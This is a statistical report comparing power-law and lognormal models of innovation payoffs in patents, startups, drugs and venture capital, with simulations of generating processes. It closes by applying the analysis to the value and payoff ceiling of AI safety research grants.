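where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal bell curve at z, and Q(z) is the fraction of cases above z. The table uses σ = 2, which is close to the values for European patents.

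| Starting point | Payoff relative to the median | Local slope | Hill estimate from all cases above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 3.9 times | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Top 5 percent | 27 times | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Top 1 percent | 105 times | 1.33 | 1.48 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 483 times | 1.68 | 1.81 |

The mean is 7.4 times the median, and the variance and every higher moment are finite. But an analyst who used only the top quarter would report an infinite mean, and one who used only the top 5 percent would report a finite mean and an infinite variance.

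The slope changes so gradually that the change is easy to miss. It rises from 0.8 to 1.2 as payoffs go from 9 to 58 times the median, a range that contains about 12 percent of all cases. In a sample of 800, that is roughly 90 cases, and a log-rank slope fitted to them has a standard error of about 0.15. The total change in slope, 0.4, is less than three standard errors.

Every lognormal curve has a slope of one somewhere. For values of σ common in these data, the slope reaches one at the top 17 percent of cases if σ is 1.5, the top 6 percent if σ is 2, and the top 1.6 percent if σ is 2.5. Researchers usually fit the top quarter, the top tenth or the top few percent, so we should expect exponents near one from lognormal payoffs as well as from power laws.

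### Testing for a power law

Clauset and colleagues devised the most widely used test for ruling out a power law. An analyst chooses the cut-off by their automatic rule and estimates the exponent above it. The analyst then generates a thousand or more artificial samples that follow the fitted power law above the cut-off and resemble the real data below it, and repeats the whole fitting procedure on each one. The p-value is the fraction of artificial samples that fit their own power law worse than the real data fit theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this fraction is 0.1 or less.

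Passing this test doesn't rule out a lognormal, so the analyst also compares the two distributions. For each payoff above the cut-off, the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability density under the power law, subtracts the logarithm of its density under the best-fitting lognormal, and then adds up these differences. The power law fits better if the sum is positive, and the lognormal fits better if it is negative. The sum counts as evidence only if it is far from zero compared with the random variation expected in a sample of that size.

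Clauset and colleagues applied both steps to 24 datasets that earlier writers had described as power laws, including wars, earthquakes, book sales and the wealth of the richest Americans. Seventeen passed the first step, the power-law test. The direct comparison ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web, and that dataset had failed the power-law test. Even for US cities, with about 580 cases in the tail, the comparison favoured neither distribution. In simulations, samples of 100 or fewer drawn from a lognormal with σ = 2 usually passed the power-law test.

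Statisticians have also criticised the automatic cut-off, the subject of *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018). According to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), Drees and co-authors showed that the chosen cut-offs tend to be too high and that the resulting exponents are less accurate than a Hill estimate can be. A high cut-off does little harm to the estimate if the tail is a power law and the sample is large. But with lognormal data, it removes the cases that would have shown the bend, so the test is less likely to reject the power law.

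#### The most powerful test

A test designed to distinguish a Pareto (power-law) tail from a lognormal one can detect a difference that a general test may miss. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) makes this argument about two earlier studies of city sizes, Eeckhout (2004) and Levy (2009), which reached opposite conclusions. Both tested the lognormal against every possible alternative, so they had little chance of detecting a Pareto tail in particular. *Gibrat's law for cities* instead uses a test by Del Castillo and Puig that compares Pareto and lognormal tails above the same cut-off.

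The test uses the logarithm of each payoff divided by the cut-off, ln(X/u). If the tail is Pareto, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution, so the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean is one. If the payoffs are lognormal, the logarithms follow the upper part of a normal distribution and the ratio is below one. It is 0.82 for the top quarter of cases, 0.87 for the top tenth and 0.92 for the top hundredth. These values don't depend on σ, because changing it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

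No other test that is unbiased between the two answers has a better chance of detecting a lognormal than this one, so we can use it to estimate roughly how much data the dispute requires. With k cases in a Pareto tail, the ratio has a standard error of about 1/√k. To detect a lognormal half the time at the 5 percent significance level, the test needs about 90 cases if they are the top quarter of the sample, 160 if they are the top tenth, and 400 if they are the top hundredth, which would require a sample of 40,000.

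The German tail has only 81 patents, from roughly the top tenth, so the best available test would usually fail to detect a lognormal tail. The Harvard and drug tails have even fewer observations. The InnoS&T survey would be large enough if it had recorded exact values.

#### What much larger samples show

Data on cities and companies, which cover many more cases, show how the dispute between power laws and lognormals can turn out. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) describes the question as settled for the 1,000 largest cities, in favour of a Pareto distribution, which is a power law.

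The evidence is less clear for company sales. Bee, Riccaboni and Schiavo (2017), in *Where Gibrat meets Zipf*, examined the sales of 2,247,547 French firms, nearly every firm in the country. They used three tests, including the one by Del Castillo and Puig, to estimate how many of the largest firms were consistent with a Pareto tail. The tests gave 1,600, 1,750 and 2,400 firms, with exponents of 1.14 to 1.18. These firms were about 0.1 percent of the total but made more than 40 percent of all sales.

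Bee and colleagues then applied the same tests to samples simulated from a lognormal fitted to the French data. The three tests found a Pareto tail at least as long as the one in the French data in 62, 71 and 25 percent of the samples. They concluded that the French data are not Pareto, even in the tail. The simulation weakens Silverberg and Verspagen's argument, because a Pareto tail above a well-chosen cut-off is not surprising if lognormal data often contain one too. The argument could still be right for patents, but it would need support from a similar simulation.

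Bee and colleagues also warn against grouping data into classes, which hides where the values lie within each class. When they grouped the French firms into seven classes, the slope was 0.89, below every exponent they estimated from the ungrouped tail, partly because the classes cover a wider range of firms. Grouping causes the same problem in the data on the six universities' royalties and the US patents.

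### The estimates together

The table lists the estimates for money and leaves out citations. The ranges in the first twelve rows are this report's own calculations from the corrected log-rank standard error. They are rough, especially for grouped data.

| Payoff | α | Cases in the tail | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 0.87 | 81 | 0.60 to 1.14 |
| US patents (grouped) | 0.43 | 63 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
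| Harvard licences | 0.71 | 30 | 0.35 to 1.07 |
| Six universities, 1991 (grouped) | 0.64 | 153 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Six universities, 1992 (grouped) | 0.65 | 186 | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| Six universities, 1993 (grouped) | 0.61 | 214 | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| Six universities, 1994 (grouped) | 0.65 | 233 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| Venture Economics investments (probably grouped) | 0.97 | 136 | 0.74 to 1.20 |
| Horsley Keogh investments (probably grouped) | 0.90 | 285 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
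| Listed startups, value in 1995 | 0.82 | 13 | 0.19 to 1.45 |
| Drugs of the 1970s | 1.22 | 23 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Drugs of 1980–1984 | 1.36 | 17 | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| Patent values and licences, Silverberg and Verspagen | 0.6 to 1 | several samples | not calculated |
| Venture estimates listed by Neumann | mostly below 1 | varies | not calculated |
| AngelList investments, Othman | 1.3 | not reported | not calculated |
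| European venture investments, Prencipe | 1.45 | under 300 | 1.27 to 1.63, from his own margin of error |
| Drug values, Sornette | 0.67 | ten averages | not calculated |

Five of the twelve calculated ranges exclude 1, and all five lie below it. These are the ranges for the US patents and for the four years of university royalties. But all five come from grouped data, and the four university figures are not independent. None of the ranges calculated from individual values excludes 1. Prencipe's range, which is not one of the twelve, lies entirely above 1.

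The ranges also leave out the effect of the choice of estimator. Bottazzi and colleagues cite a study of the 500 largest listed US companies between 1978 and 2004. The Hill estimate of the exponent for their market values averaged 1.095, while the corrected log-rank slope averaged 0.869. A power law has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 1, so the choice of estimator determines whether the average estimate implies a finite mean.

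Across the twelve samples, Scherer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.83 between the top-tenth share and the right-tail slope. Power laws and lognormals would both produce a negative correlation, since a heavier tail concentrates value and lowers the slope, so the sizes of the share and slope are more informative. If German patent values are lognormal and the top tenth holds 88 percent of the total, σ is 2.46. In a very large sample of such values, the log-rank slope would be 0.37 over all cases and 0.97 over a tail containing the same fraction of cases as the German one. The measured slopes were 0.42 and 0.87, so one lognormal accounts reasonably well for the share and both slopes.

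The same calculation fails for the US patents, whose top-tenth share of 81 to 85 percent implies a right-tail slope of 0.84 to 0.90, about twice the measured 0.43. Their tail could be heavier than a lognormal's, or the mismatch could come from the wide classes and the assumed average for the top class. Scherer and colleagues also assumed a lognormal when they estimated top-tenth shares from grouped data, so the shares are not fully independent evidence.

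### How much the dispute matters in practice

A finite mean is useful to a funder only if a realistic number of projects brings the average close to it. For a lognormal payoff, the standard error of the average of n independent projects, as a fraction of the mean, is

√((e^(σ²) − 1) / n).

When σ = 2, e^(σ²) − 1 is 53.6, so it takes about 5,400 projects to reduce the standard error to 10 percent of the mean. The number of projects needed rises very quickly with σ.

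| σ | Mean relative to the median | Share of value in the top 1 percent | Projects needed for a 10 percent standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 9 percent | 170 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 times | 20 percent | 850 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 37 percent | 5,400 |
| 2.5 | 23 times | 57 percent | 52,000 |
| 3 | 90 times | 75 percent | 810,000 |

Few funders support 5,400 projects, and projects in one field are rarely independent. Suppose a funder supports 100 independent projects whose returns are lognormal with σ = 2. The chance that none of them is in the top 1 percent of all projects is 37 percent. If none is, the expected return per project is only 63 percent of the true mean. The funder's records would then understate the average value of such projects, and the funder could not detect this from the records alone.

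For budgets of this size, a lognormal and a power law with α below one have similar effects. Under both, a few projects produce most of the return, past averages are poor guides to future ones, and the typical return per unit of money rises as the funder adds projects. Under the lognormal, this rise eventually stops. With σ = 2, the typical return can grow at most 7.4-fold, from the median of a single project to the mean. Under a power law with α = 0.7, every further hundredfold increase in the number of projects raises the typical return another sevenfold.

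The dispute matters much more when a funder needs to know the mean itself, for example to decide how much to pay for a project. Suppose the top 5 percent of the lognormal with σ = 2 is replaced with a power law whose exponent is 1.03, the lognormal's slope at that point. In a sample of 500 projects, the expected number of payoffs above 105 times the median is 5 under the lognormal and about 6 under the power law. Above 483 times the median, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 1.3. One sample of 500 could not reliably distinguish the two distributions.

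The two distributions differ widely further out in the tail. A payoff of more than 10,000 times the median has a chance of about 1 in 480,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 8,900 under the power law. The mean is 7.4 times the median under the lognormal and almost 50 times under the power law. Lowering the power law's exponent from 1.03 to 1, a change smaller than the standard error of any slope in the table of estimates, would make its mean infinite.

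## What processes produce such tails

The available samples are too small to show whether most innovation payoffs follow a power law or a lognormal. The process behind the payoffs also provides evidence, because some processes produce a lognormal, some produce a power law and some cap the payoff. We can expect an exponent measured in one field to hold in another only if a similar process is at work in both.

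### Random percentage growth

In 1931 the economist Robert Gibrat proposed that firms grow by a long series of random percentage changes that don't depend on the firm's size. Because these changes multiply, a Gibrat process produces a lognormal payoff.

Scherer and colleagues checked whether share prices behave this way, using the 53 listed startups whose slopes fell over time. The standard deviation of the monthly change in a company's share value averaged 18.6 percentage points. After adjusting for market-wide movements, they found no significant correlation between changes in successive months for 44 of the 53 companies.

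One simulation started 100 companies at $1,000 each, with monthly growth that averaged 1.03 percent and had a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points.

| Months | Top-tenth share | Slope, all 100 companies | Slope, top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.3 percent | 0.93 | 2.29 |
| 48 | 48.7 percent | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| 72 | 57.6 percent | 0.51 | 1.07 |
| 96 | 62.0 percent | 0.47 | 1.09 |
| 120 | 67.0 percent | 0.41 | 1.00 |

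The real startups ended with a similar top-tenth share, 62 percent, and a right-tail slope of 0.72. Both right-tail slopes have a standard error of nearly 0.3, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Average growth of 1.03 percent a month multiplies the expected value by 3.4 over ten years, yet in the simulation the 50th-ranked company finished with only $459, while the luckiest reached $76,848. A fall of 18.6 percent followed by a rise of 18.6 percent leaves a loss of 3.5 percent, so volatility lowers the typical company's value while a few lucky companies raise the average.

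Three of the four most valuable companies at the end had already been among the top 13 after 48 months. Every company had the same prospects every month by construction, so their early lead came from luck rather than quality, and those early gains remained part of their final value.

A Gibrat process has no fixed exponent, because the values keep spreading out, as in the earlier example with Cochrane's figures. In this simulation, the standard deviation of the logarithm reaches about 2.1 after ten years. In a very large sample, the slope of the top quarter would drop below one after about nine years and keep falling. Beare and Toda (2017), in *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, credit Michal Kalecki with pointing out in 1945 that such a distribution never stabilizes. Jones and Kim note that random exponential growth needs some "tweak" to produce a Pareto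 distribution. One such change is to let the growth stop at different times.

### Growth that stops at a random time

Suppose that a project's value starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate μ, and that the growth stops at a constant rate δ per year, whatever the project's age. The chance that it lasts longer than t years is e^(−δt). The value V exceeds x only if the growth lasts longer than ln(x)/μ years, so

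P(V > x) = e^(−δ·ln(x)/μ) = x^(−δ/μ).

This is an exact Pareto distribution with α = δ/μ, the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. Jones (2014) uses the same derivation in *Pareto and Piketty* to explain why top incomes follow a power law.

Each project's value grows at rate μ until the project stops, and projects stop at rate δ. If μ is larger than δ, the tail exponent is below one. The few projects that stop late then contribute more to the total value than the many that stop early, and the average is infinite.

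Neumann applied this model to venture capital in his Reaction Wheel post. He assumed that investors hold shares for four years on average, which gives a stopping rate of 0.25 a year, and that company values grow by about 30 percent a year, or 26 percent with continuous compounding. The tail exponent is then 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, close to many of the estimates he had collected. But both inputs are rules of thumb, and the result is sensitive to them. Growth of 20 percent a year gives an exponent of 1.37, and growth of 40 percent gives 0.74. An exponent of 1.3, which Othman measured on AngelList, would require growth of about 21 percent.

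Steady growth also cannot explain the largest multiples. At 30 percent a year, an investment takes about 33 years to reach 5,000 times its cost, far longer than the ten-year life of a typical fund. The most successful companies must have grown much faster than the rest.

#### Adding volatility

Beare and Toda describe a version by William Reed in which growth is random as well as its stopping time. If μ is now the growth rate of the expected value and σ the standard deviation of the yearly change in its logarithm, α is the positive solution of

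(σ²/2)·α² + (μ − σ²/2)·α − δ = 0.

Setting α to one reduces the left side to μ − δ, so the exponent is one exactly when the growth and stopping rates are equal, however volatile the growth is. Higher volatility moves the exponent closer to one but never past it. The table uses a stopping rate of 0.25 and Cochrane's estimate of 0.89 for the yearly standard deviation.

| Expected growth, continuously compounded | α with steady growth | α with volatile growth |
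|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 26 percent a year | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 40 percent a year | 0.63 | 0.79 |

This may partly explain why venture estimates are so close to one. Neumann suggests instead that when fast-growing companies are plentiful and exponents are low, investors raise more money and back more companies until the exponent returns to one, but he does not test this.

If the companies in the Gibrat simulation stopped growing at random times, after ten years on average, the formula would give a true power law with α of about 0.93 and an infinite mean. When they all grow for exactly ten years, the top-quarter slope is almost the same, but the distribution is lognormal and has a finite mean.

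#### When the conditions fail

According to *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* (2020), the power law requires only that the probability of very long stopping times falls exponentially, so the full distribution need not be exactly exponential. A fixed maximum stopping time removes the power law far out in the tail. It caps the payoff if growth is steady, and leaves a tail as thin as a lognormal's if growth is volatile.

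Growth that slows with age also thins the tail. Othman found that startup growth drops in the second year after the first funding and keeps falling. The comparisons of early and later years in his Kauffman Fellows interview fit a growth rate inversely proportional to age. Value then rises only as a power of age. If all companies followed the same path and the same fraction of those remaining stopped growing each year, the tail would be thinner than any power law. The infinite mean that Othman reported for seed investments therefore probably comes from differences in how fast companies grew rather than how long.

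Beare and Toda show how much persistent differences in growth can matter. The populations of Japanese municipalities have a tail exponent of about 1.3. Their random growth model, estimated from census data for 1970 to 2010, implied an exponent of 8 to 9 when it treated each period's growth as independent of the last. When they let municipalities move between several growth states, so that fast growth could persist, the implied exponent was close to 1.3. Among the listed startups, by contrast, Scherer and colleagues found a significant continuation of early upward trends in only 6 of 53 companies, including Microsoft.

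Random growth can also produce a power law without any stopping if sizes cannot fall below some floor. Beare and Toda credit Gabaix (1999) with using this to explain why the exponent for city populations is slightly above one. If the average size is fixed and the smallest is a fraction m of it, the formula for a Pareto mean gives α = 1/(1 − m), which is always above one and is 1.11 when m is a tenth. This explanation fits patents poorly because nothing stops a patent's value from falling to zero.

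### Success in several stages

A research project must usually work technically, reach the market and then earn enough to justify its cost. About 37 percent of the projects that Mansfield studied passed the first two stages, and 74 percent of those also passed the third, so about 27 percent passed all three.

Scherer and colleagues tested whether the three stages alone could produce a skewed distribution of profits. For each of 156 simulated firms, they drew three success probabilities from uniform distributions centered on Mansfield's averages. The first ranged from 0.14 to 1, the second from 0.30 to 1 and the third from 0.48 to 1. They multiplied the three probabilities together, then by 1,000, to get the firm's profit.

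The top tenth of firms received only 23.8 percent of the profits, and the slope for the 39 most profitable firms was 4.33. The payoff could never exceed 1,000, which is less than four times the average of 274. The three factors also varied too little to produce a heavy tail. The logarithm of their product has a calculated standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 2.1 for the Gibrat process after ten years. Reaching a standard deviation of 2 would take about 28 such factors.

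The simulation uses a firm's chance of success as its profit. Simulating actual successes and failures would not create a heavy tail either. About 27 percent of firms would earn 1,000 and the rest nothing, so the top tenth would earn 37 percent of the total. The stages determine which firms succeed, so a heavy tail has to come from differences in how much successful firms earn. Scherer and colleagues note that Mansfield's projects came mostly from large, established companies and may have been less risky than those in the other samples.

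### Innovation races

Scherer and colleagues built a more detailed model in which firms compete for profit opportunities of different sizes. Each simulated innovation begins with one such opportunity, defined as the most profit the market could yield in a year. Several firms try to develop the product, and random draws decide when each one finishes. Earlier entrants get larger market shares. Each later firm's share is 37, 61 or 78 percent of the previous entrant's, depending on how strong the advantage of entering early is. Sales build up over several years. If there are more than about three equally strong firms, price competition destroys part of the profit, and with four equal firms only 44 percent of the opportunity remains. Eventually a better technology from outside makes the product obsolete.

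They varied three assumptions:

- **The size of opportunities.** These were either spread fairly evenly between $100 and $1,000 a year or skewed like the sizes of 298 US manufacturing industries.
- **Entry.** Either about five firms entered regardless of the size of the opportunity, or larger opportunities attracted more firms.
- **Obsolescence.** Either its timing was unrelated to profits, or it came sooner and eroded profits faster when there was more profit to take.

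Each of the first 20 runs simulated 120 innovations. The results below are for the first firm to enter each market.

| Opportunities | Entry | Obsolescence | Runs | Top-tenth share | Slope, right tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | Either | Either | 8 | 23 to 27 percent | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Skewed | Independent of size | Independent of size | 3 | 45 to 55 percent | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Skewed | Independent of size | Depends on size | 3 | 32 to 45 percent | 1.4 to 2.2 |
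| Skewed | Depends on size | Independent of size | 3 | 29 to 40 percent | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| Skewed | Depends on size | Depends on size | 3 | 26 to 30 percent | 2.2 to 2.5 |

The results came near the drug data, whose slopes were 1.22 and 1.36, only when opportunities were skewed in size and entry did not depend on that size. Much of the resulting tail was already in the inputs, since the top tenth of the skewed opportunities held 45 percent of the total and the slope of their top quarter was 1.41. The race made the distribution only slightly more skewed. Scherer and colleagues find skewed opportunities plausible because product sales are skewed even in narrow categories, but this does not explain why some markets are so much larger than others.

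Competition thins the tail when it takes a larger share of profit in larger markets. A market ten times larger gives the first firm about ten times the profit if it attracts no additional competitors, but less if it attracts more firms, which divide the market and compete on price. If profit rises only as the 0.6 power of market size, a tail exponent of 1.41 for market size becomes 1.41/0.6, or 2.35, for profit. Obsolescence also thins the tail when more profitable products become obsolete sooner.

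Economic theory usually assumes free entry, so the better fit without it needs an explanation. Scherer and colleagues suggest that firms may be unable to tell in advance which opportunities are large. Firms also have specialised skills, as Henderson and Cockburn found for drug research, so they cannot all move to the most promising market.

The slopes are weaker evidence against size-dependent entry than they appear. There are only three runs for each set of assumptions with skewed opportunities, and the slopes in one set range from 1.5 to 2.7. The 95 percent interval for the drugs of 1980–1984, 0.4 to 2.3, includes the slopes of 10 of the 12 runs with skewed opportunities. The top-tenth shares distinguish the cases better, since they were 48 and 55 percent for drugs and at most 40 percent in every run with size-dependent entry.

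Scherer and colleagues tried 20 more runs to obtain heavier tails. In one group, market shares changed by random percentages each year, but the distributions were no more skewed than before. Because the shares in a market must add up to one, a dominant firm has little room to grow. Making a strong first-mover advantage three times as likely also changed little. Counting second entrants as well as first ones raised the top tenth's share in all seven cases but had no consistent effect on the slope. Reducing the number of entrants and using market shares based on business surveys did not improve the match.

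None of the 40 runs reached the concentration found in individual patents or produced right-tail slopes below one, like those found for startups. The model may leave out an important source of variation, or real opportunities may be more skewed than the sizes of manufacturing industries.

### Success that attracts further use

In all of these processes, past success has no direct effect on a project's later prospects. But inventors often build on ideas that others have already used, so one success can make the next more likely. Sanditov modelled patent citations this way, using an urn model in which each patent is an urn, each citation is a ball, and an urn with more balls is more likely to receive the next one.

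The set of patents is fixed, and citations arrive one at a time. A patent that already has c citations receives the next one with a probability proportional to

v₀ + c^a.

The constant v₀ gives uncited patents a chance of being cited, and the feedback power *a* sets how strongly citations attract more citations. Sanditov writes this power as α, but it is not a tail exponent.

When a = 1, the attraction is proportional to the number of citations, apart from v₀. This version was a good match for the 98 percent of 1989 US patents that had up to about 30 citations. But its tail falls exponentially, and the real tail was heavier.

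Sanditov got a much better match with a = 1.26 for US patents and 1.3 for European ones. With the US values, a patent with 50 citations is about 15 times as likely to receive the next citation as a patent with 5. The simulated counts matched the real ones up to about 150 citations in the US data, and both had tail exponents between 3 and 4. The same power also fitted data-processing patents on their own, although these received more citations on average.

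The exponent describes citations after about ten years. In the long run, any feedback power above one leads to a single patent receiving almost all the citations, so the tail depends on when the analyst stops counting, as it does in a Gibrat process.

A good fit does not prove that citations attract more citations. With a = 1, Sanditov's model gives exactly the same distribution of counts as a model without feedback, in which patents differ in appeal from the start and each citation is an independent draw. Sanditov's assumption that all patents start out equal, apart from a few early citations, therefore cannot be tested with citation counts alone. The model also doesn't explain the exponents of 0.6 to 1 for money, because those are far below the exponents for citations.

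Growth in proportion to size can produce a power law if new items keep arriving. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a model that Udny Yule proposed in 1925 for the number of species in a genus. Every species is equally likely to split in two, so large genera gain species faster. For every m new species that join existing genera, one more founds a new genus.

The earlier formula gives the exponent if we replace stopping times with ages. If the total number of species grows at rate s, the number of genera also grows at rate s, and their ages are exponentially distributed with that rate. Each existing genus grows at an average rate of s·m/(m + 1). Dividing s by this rate gives α = 1 + 1/m, which is always above one. Sanditov's patents all date from the same year, so they lack the age differences that produce this power law.

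### The processes compared

| Process | What it needs | Tail it gives | Can the mean be infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random percentage growth for a fixed time | Many independent changes, unrelated to size | Lognormal; top-quarter slope of 1.00 after 120 months in the simulation | No |
| Growth that stops at a random time | Growth that does not slow with age; no limit on duration or size | Power law; with steady growth, α = stopping rate / growth rate | Yes, if growth is at least as fast as stopping |
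| Random growth above a floor | A smallest possible size and a fixed average | Power law with α above one, and close to one if the floor is low | No |
| Success in a few stages | A few factors, each with an upper limit | Payoff with a ceiling; slope of 4.33 in the simulation | No |
| Innovation race | Skewed opportunities; entry and obsolescence independent of their size | Close to the tail of the opportunities; slopes of 1.1 to 1.3 in the simulation | Only if the opportunities have an infinite mean |
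| Proportional feedback among items of the same age | Each use raises the chance of the next in proportion | Exponential | No |
| Stronger than proportional feedback among items of the same age | A feedback power above one | Heavy for a time; α of 3 to 4 for patent citations after about ten years | No |
| Proportional feedback with new arrivals | A steady stream of new items | Power law with α = 1 + 1/m | No |

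## What the value of AI safety research is, and what is known of its spread

Patents, startups and drugs earn money, so researchers can try to measure their payoffs. AI safety research has no comparable income. It aims to make serious harm from advanced AI systems less likely or less severe.

Take a single possible catastrophe. Let p₀ be its probability if a project never happens, p₁ its probability if the project goes ahead, and S what is at stake. The project's payoff is

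V = (p₀ − p₁) · S.

If the harm L can vary in size, the payoff V is the expected harm without the project minus the expected harm with it. Expected harm is the area under the curve P(L > x), so V is the area between the curves without and with the project. The payoff is negative if a project makes harm more likely, for example by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner.

The payoff depends on what would have happened otherwise. If another team would have published the same method a month later, the project is worth only the benefit of having the method a month earlier. If two methods would each remove a risk completely, neither has any value by this definition as long as the other exists. An alternative measure, the Shapley value, averages a project's contribution over every order in which the projects could have arrived, so it would give each method half the credit.

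The payoff can't be observed afterwards either. If a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the outcome is the same with or without it 999 times out of 1,000. Realised payoffs would be either zero or the full stake, S, which leaves no tail to measure. A tail exponent for safety research can therefore describe only how the reduction in probability, p₀ − p₁, varies between projects, as judged once the research is finished. S is the same for every project, so its size does not make the tail heavier.

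*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) estimates, as an example, how much GovAI, an AI governance research group then at Oxford, reduces risk. Sempere assumed a 12 percent chance that somebody builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30 percent chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90 percent chance that DeepMind is then the company that builds it. He guessed that GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50 to 55 percent. These numbers multiply to a risk reduction of 0.16 percentage points, but Sempere gives 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50 percent. He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 0.52 percentage points, but the ranges he lists give an average of about 0.052, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. The estimate would be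 imprecise even without these errors, because he thought the 5-point improvement could be below 0.5 or above 5.

### Private value, citations and adoption

The owner of an innovation usually receives only a small share of its value to society. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated how much of the benefit of technological advances in the United States from 1948 to 2001 producers kept as extra profit. He concluded that they captured "only a miniscule fraction" and that most went to consumers.

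If owners keep only a small share of their innovations' social value, that does not by itself change the tail exponent. Let W be an innovation's social value and s the share its owner keeps. The private value sW has the same exponent as W if s is the same for every innovation or varies independently of W. The same reasoning applies to random errors in patent owners' answers.

The private and social exponents differ if the share depends on the innovation's size. Suppose s falls as W^(−θ), perhaps because large successes attract more imitators. Private value then grows as W^(1−θ), and the social exponent is (1 − θ) times the private one. With θ = 0.3, a private exponent of 1.3 corresponds to a social exponent of 0.91, so private value would have a finite mean but social value would not. If owners of large innovations instead keep a larger share, the social tail is thinner than the private one.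 Nordhaus estimated totals for the economy and for major industries, so his estimates cannot show how the share varies between individual innovations.

A safety method that its inventors publish for anyone to use may have almost no private value, however much it benefits the world. Citations are easier to count, but patent citations have tail exponents of 3 to 5, while monetary values have exponents of 0.6 to 1. Citation counts for safety papers could therefore badly understate the tail of the papers' value.

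Adoption by AI laboratories is a closer measure of value, but it still measures use rather than reduced risk. A laboratory may adopt a method because it is cheap or makes a product more pleasant, and the method may replace one that worked almost as well. A result showing that a planned safeguard would fail can greatly reduce risk even if no one adopts a new method.

### The ceiling on the payoff

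A project cannot remove more risk than exists, so its payoff cannot exceed p₀ · S. The limit is lower in Sempere's GovAI example. Under his assumptions, the chance that DeepMind builds the system in Britain before 2030 and things go badly is 1.6 percent. Perfect work on that one scenario could remove at most those 1.6 percentage points of risk, only ten times the effect he assumed.

If payoffs have a ceiling, their mean is finite whatever exponent a sample suggests. But a ceiling that no project comes near has no effect on the payoffs a funder sees. If payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 0.7, and any payoff above H counts as H, each project reaches the ceiling with probability H^(−0.7). The ceiling therefore starts to matter at around n = H^0.7 projects, when an average of one project reaches it and the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

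| | H = 1,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one project reaches the ceiling | 0.8 percent | 0.006 percent |
| Projects before one typically reaches it (H^0.7) | 126 | about 16,000 |
| Mean payoff | 24 | 208 |
| Projects needed for a 10 percent standard error | about 2,000 | about 224,000 |

*Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) examines how far a heavy-tailed payoff with a ceiling behaves like one without. As the sample size n and the ceiling H grow together, the paper calls the truncation soft if the expected number of cases beyond the ceiling, n · P(X > H), shrinks to zero, and hard if it grows without limit. The total payoff, suitably rescaled, has the same heavy-tailed limit under soft truncation as it would without a ceiling, but under hard truncation its limit is the normal distribution.

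The proof for the soft case is that the capped and uncapped totals differ only if at least one project exceeds the ceiling, and the probability of that is at most n · H^(−α). For 100 projects and a ceiling of one million, it is 0.6 percent, so the funder of those projects could hardly distinguish the bounded payoff from one with an infinite mean. At n = H^0.7, the expected number of projects above the ceiling is one. This case is neither soft nor hard, so the figures of 126 and 16,000 mark a gradual transition. Chakrabarty (2011), in *Effect of truncation on large deviations for heavy-tailed random vectors*, extended the question to the probability of unusually large totals.

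Spreading a budget can have the same effect even when payoffs have a ceiling. Ibragimov and Walden show in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that pooling heavy-tailed losses can still make bad outcomes worse when the losses are bounded, provided the range of possible losses is wide enough. They consider unbounded tails a reasonable approximation when the number of assets is small relative to the width of that range. For gains, the same reasoning favours spreading at payoffs well below the ceiling. In the example, spreading can raise the typical return about ninefold for H = 1,000, from the median of 2.7 to the mean of 24, and about 77-fold for H = 1,000,000.

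#### Where the ceiling might lie

The ratio H is the total existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, divided by the risk that the smallest project removes. Nobody has measured either. Sempere cites an estimate that society should be prepared to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. At $100 million, a $100,000 grant breaks even if it removes 0.00001 percentage points. If the smallest grants just break even and the total risk is 10 percent, H is one million. At $1 billion, H is ten million, and it typically takes about 79,000 projects for one to reach the ceiling. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a funder with a few hundred projects could be far below the ceiling.

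However, all projects reduce the same risk, so their combined payoff also has a ceiling. If payoffs simply added up, the total would typically pass H after about 5,700 projects for an H of one million and about 28,000 for an H of ten million, well before any single project typically reached it. In practice, payoffs would stop adding up because each success leaves less risk for other projects to remove. If two projects can each halve a risk of 10 percent, the first removes 5 percentage points and the second only 2.5. Payoffs are therefore not independent when one project succeeds on a large scale, even if the teams never meet.

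#### How the ceiling affects the mean

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) examines quantities with a very distant upper limit, such as war deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population. If every recorded case lies far below the limit, an analyst may estimate an exponent below one and conclude that the mean is infinite. The true mean, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean, is finite but depends on cases that have not yet occurred. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) describes pandemic deaths in the same way.

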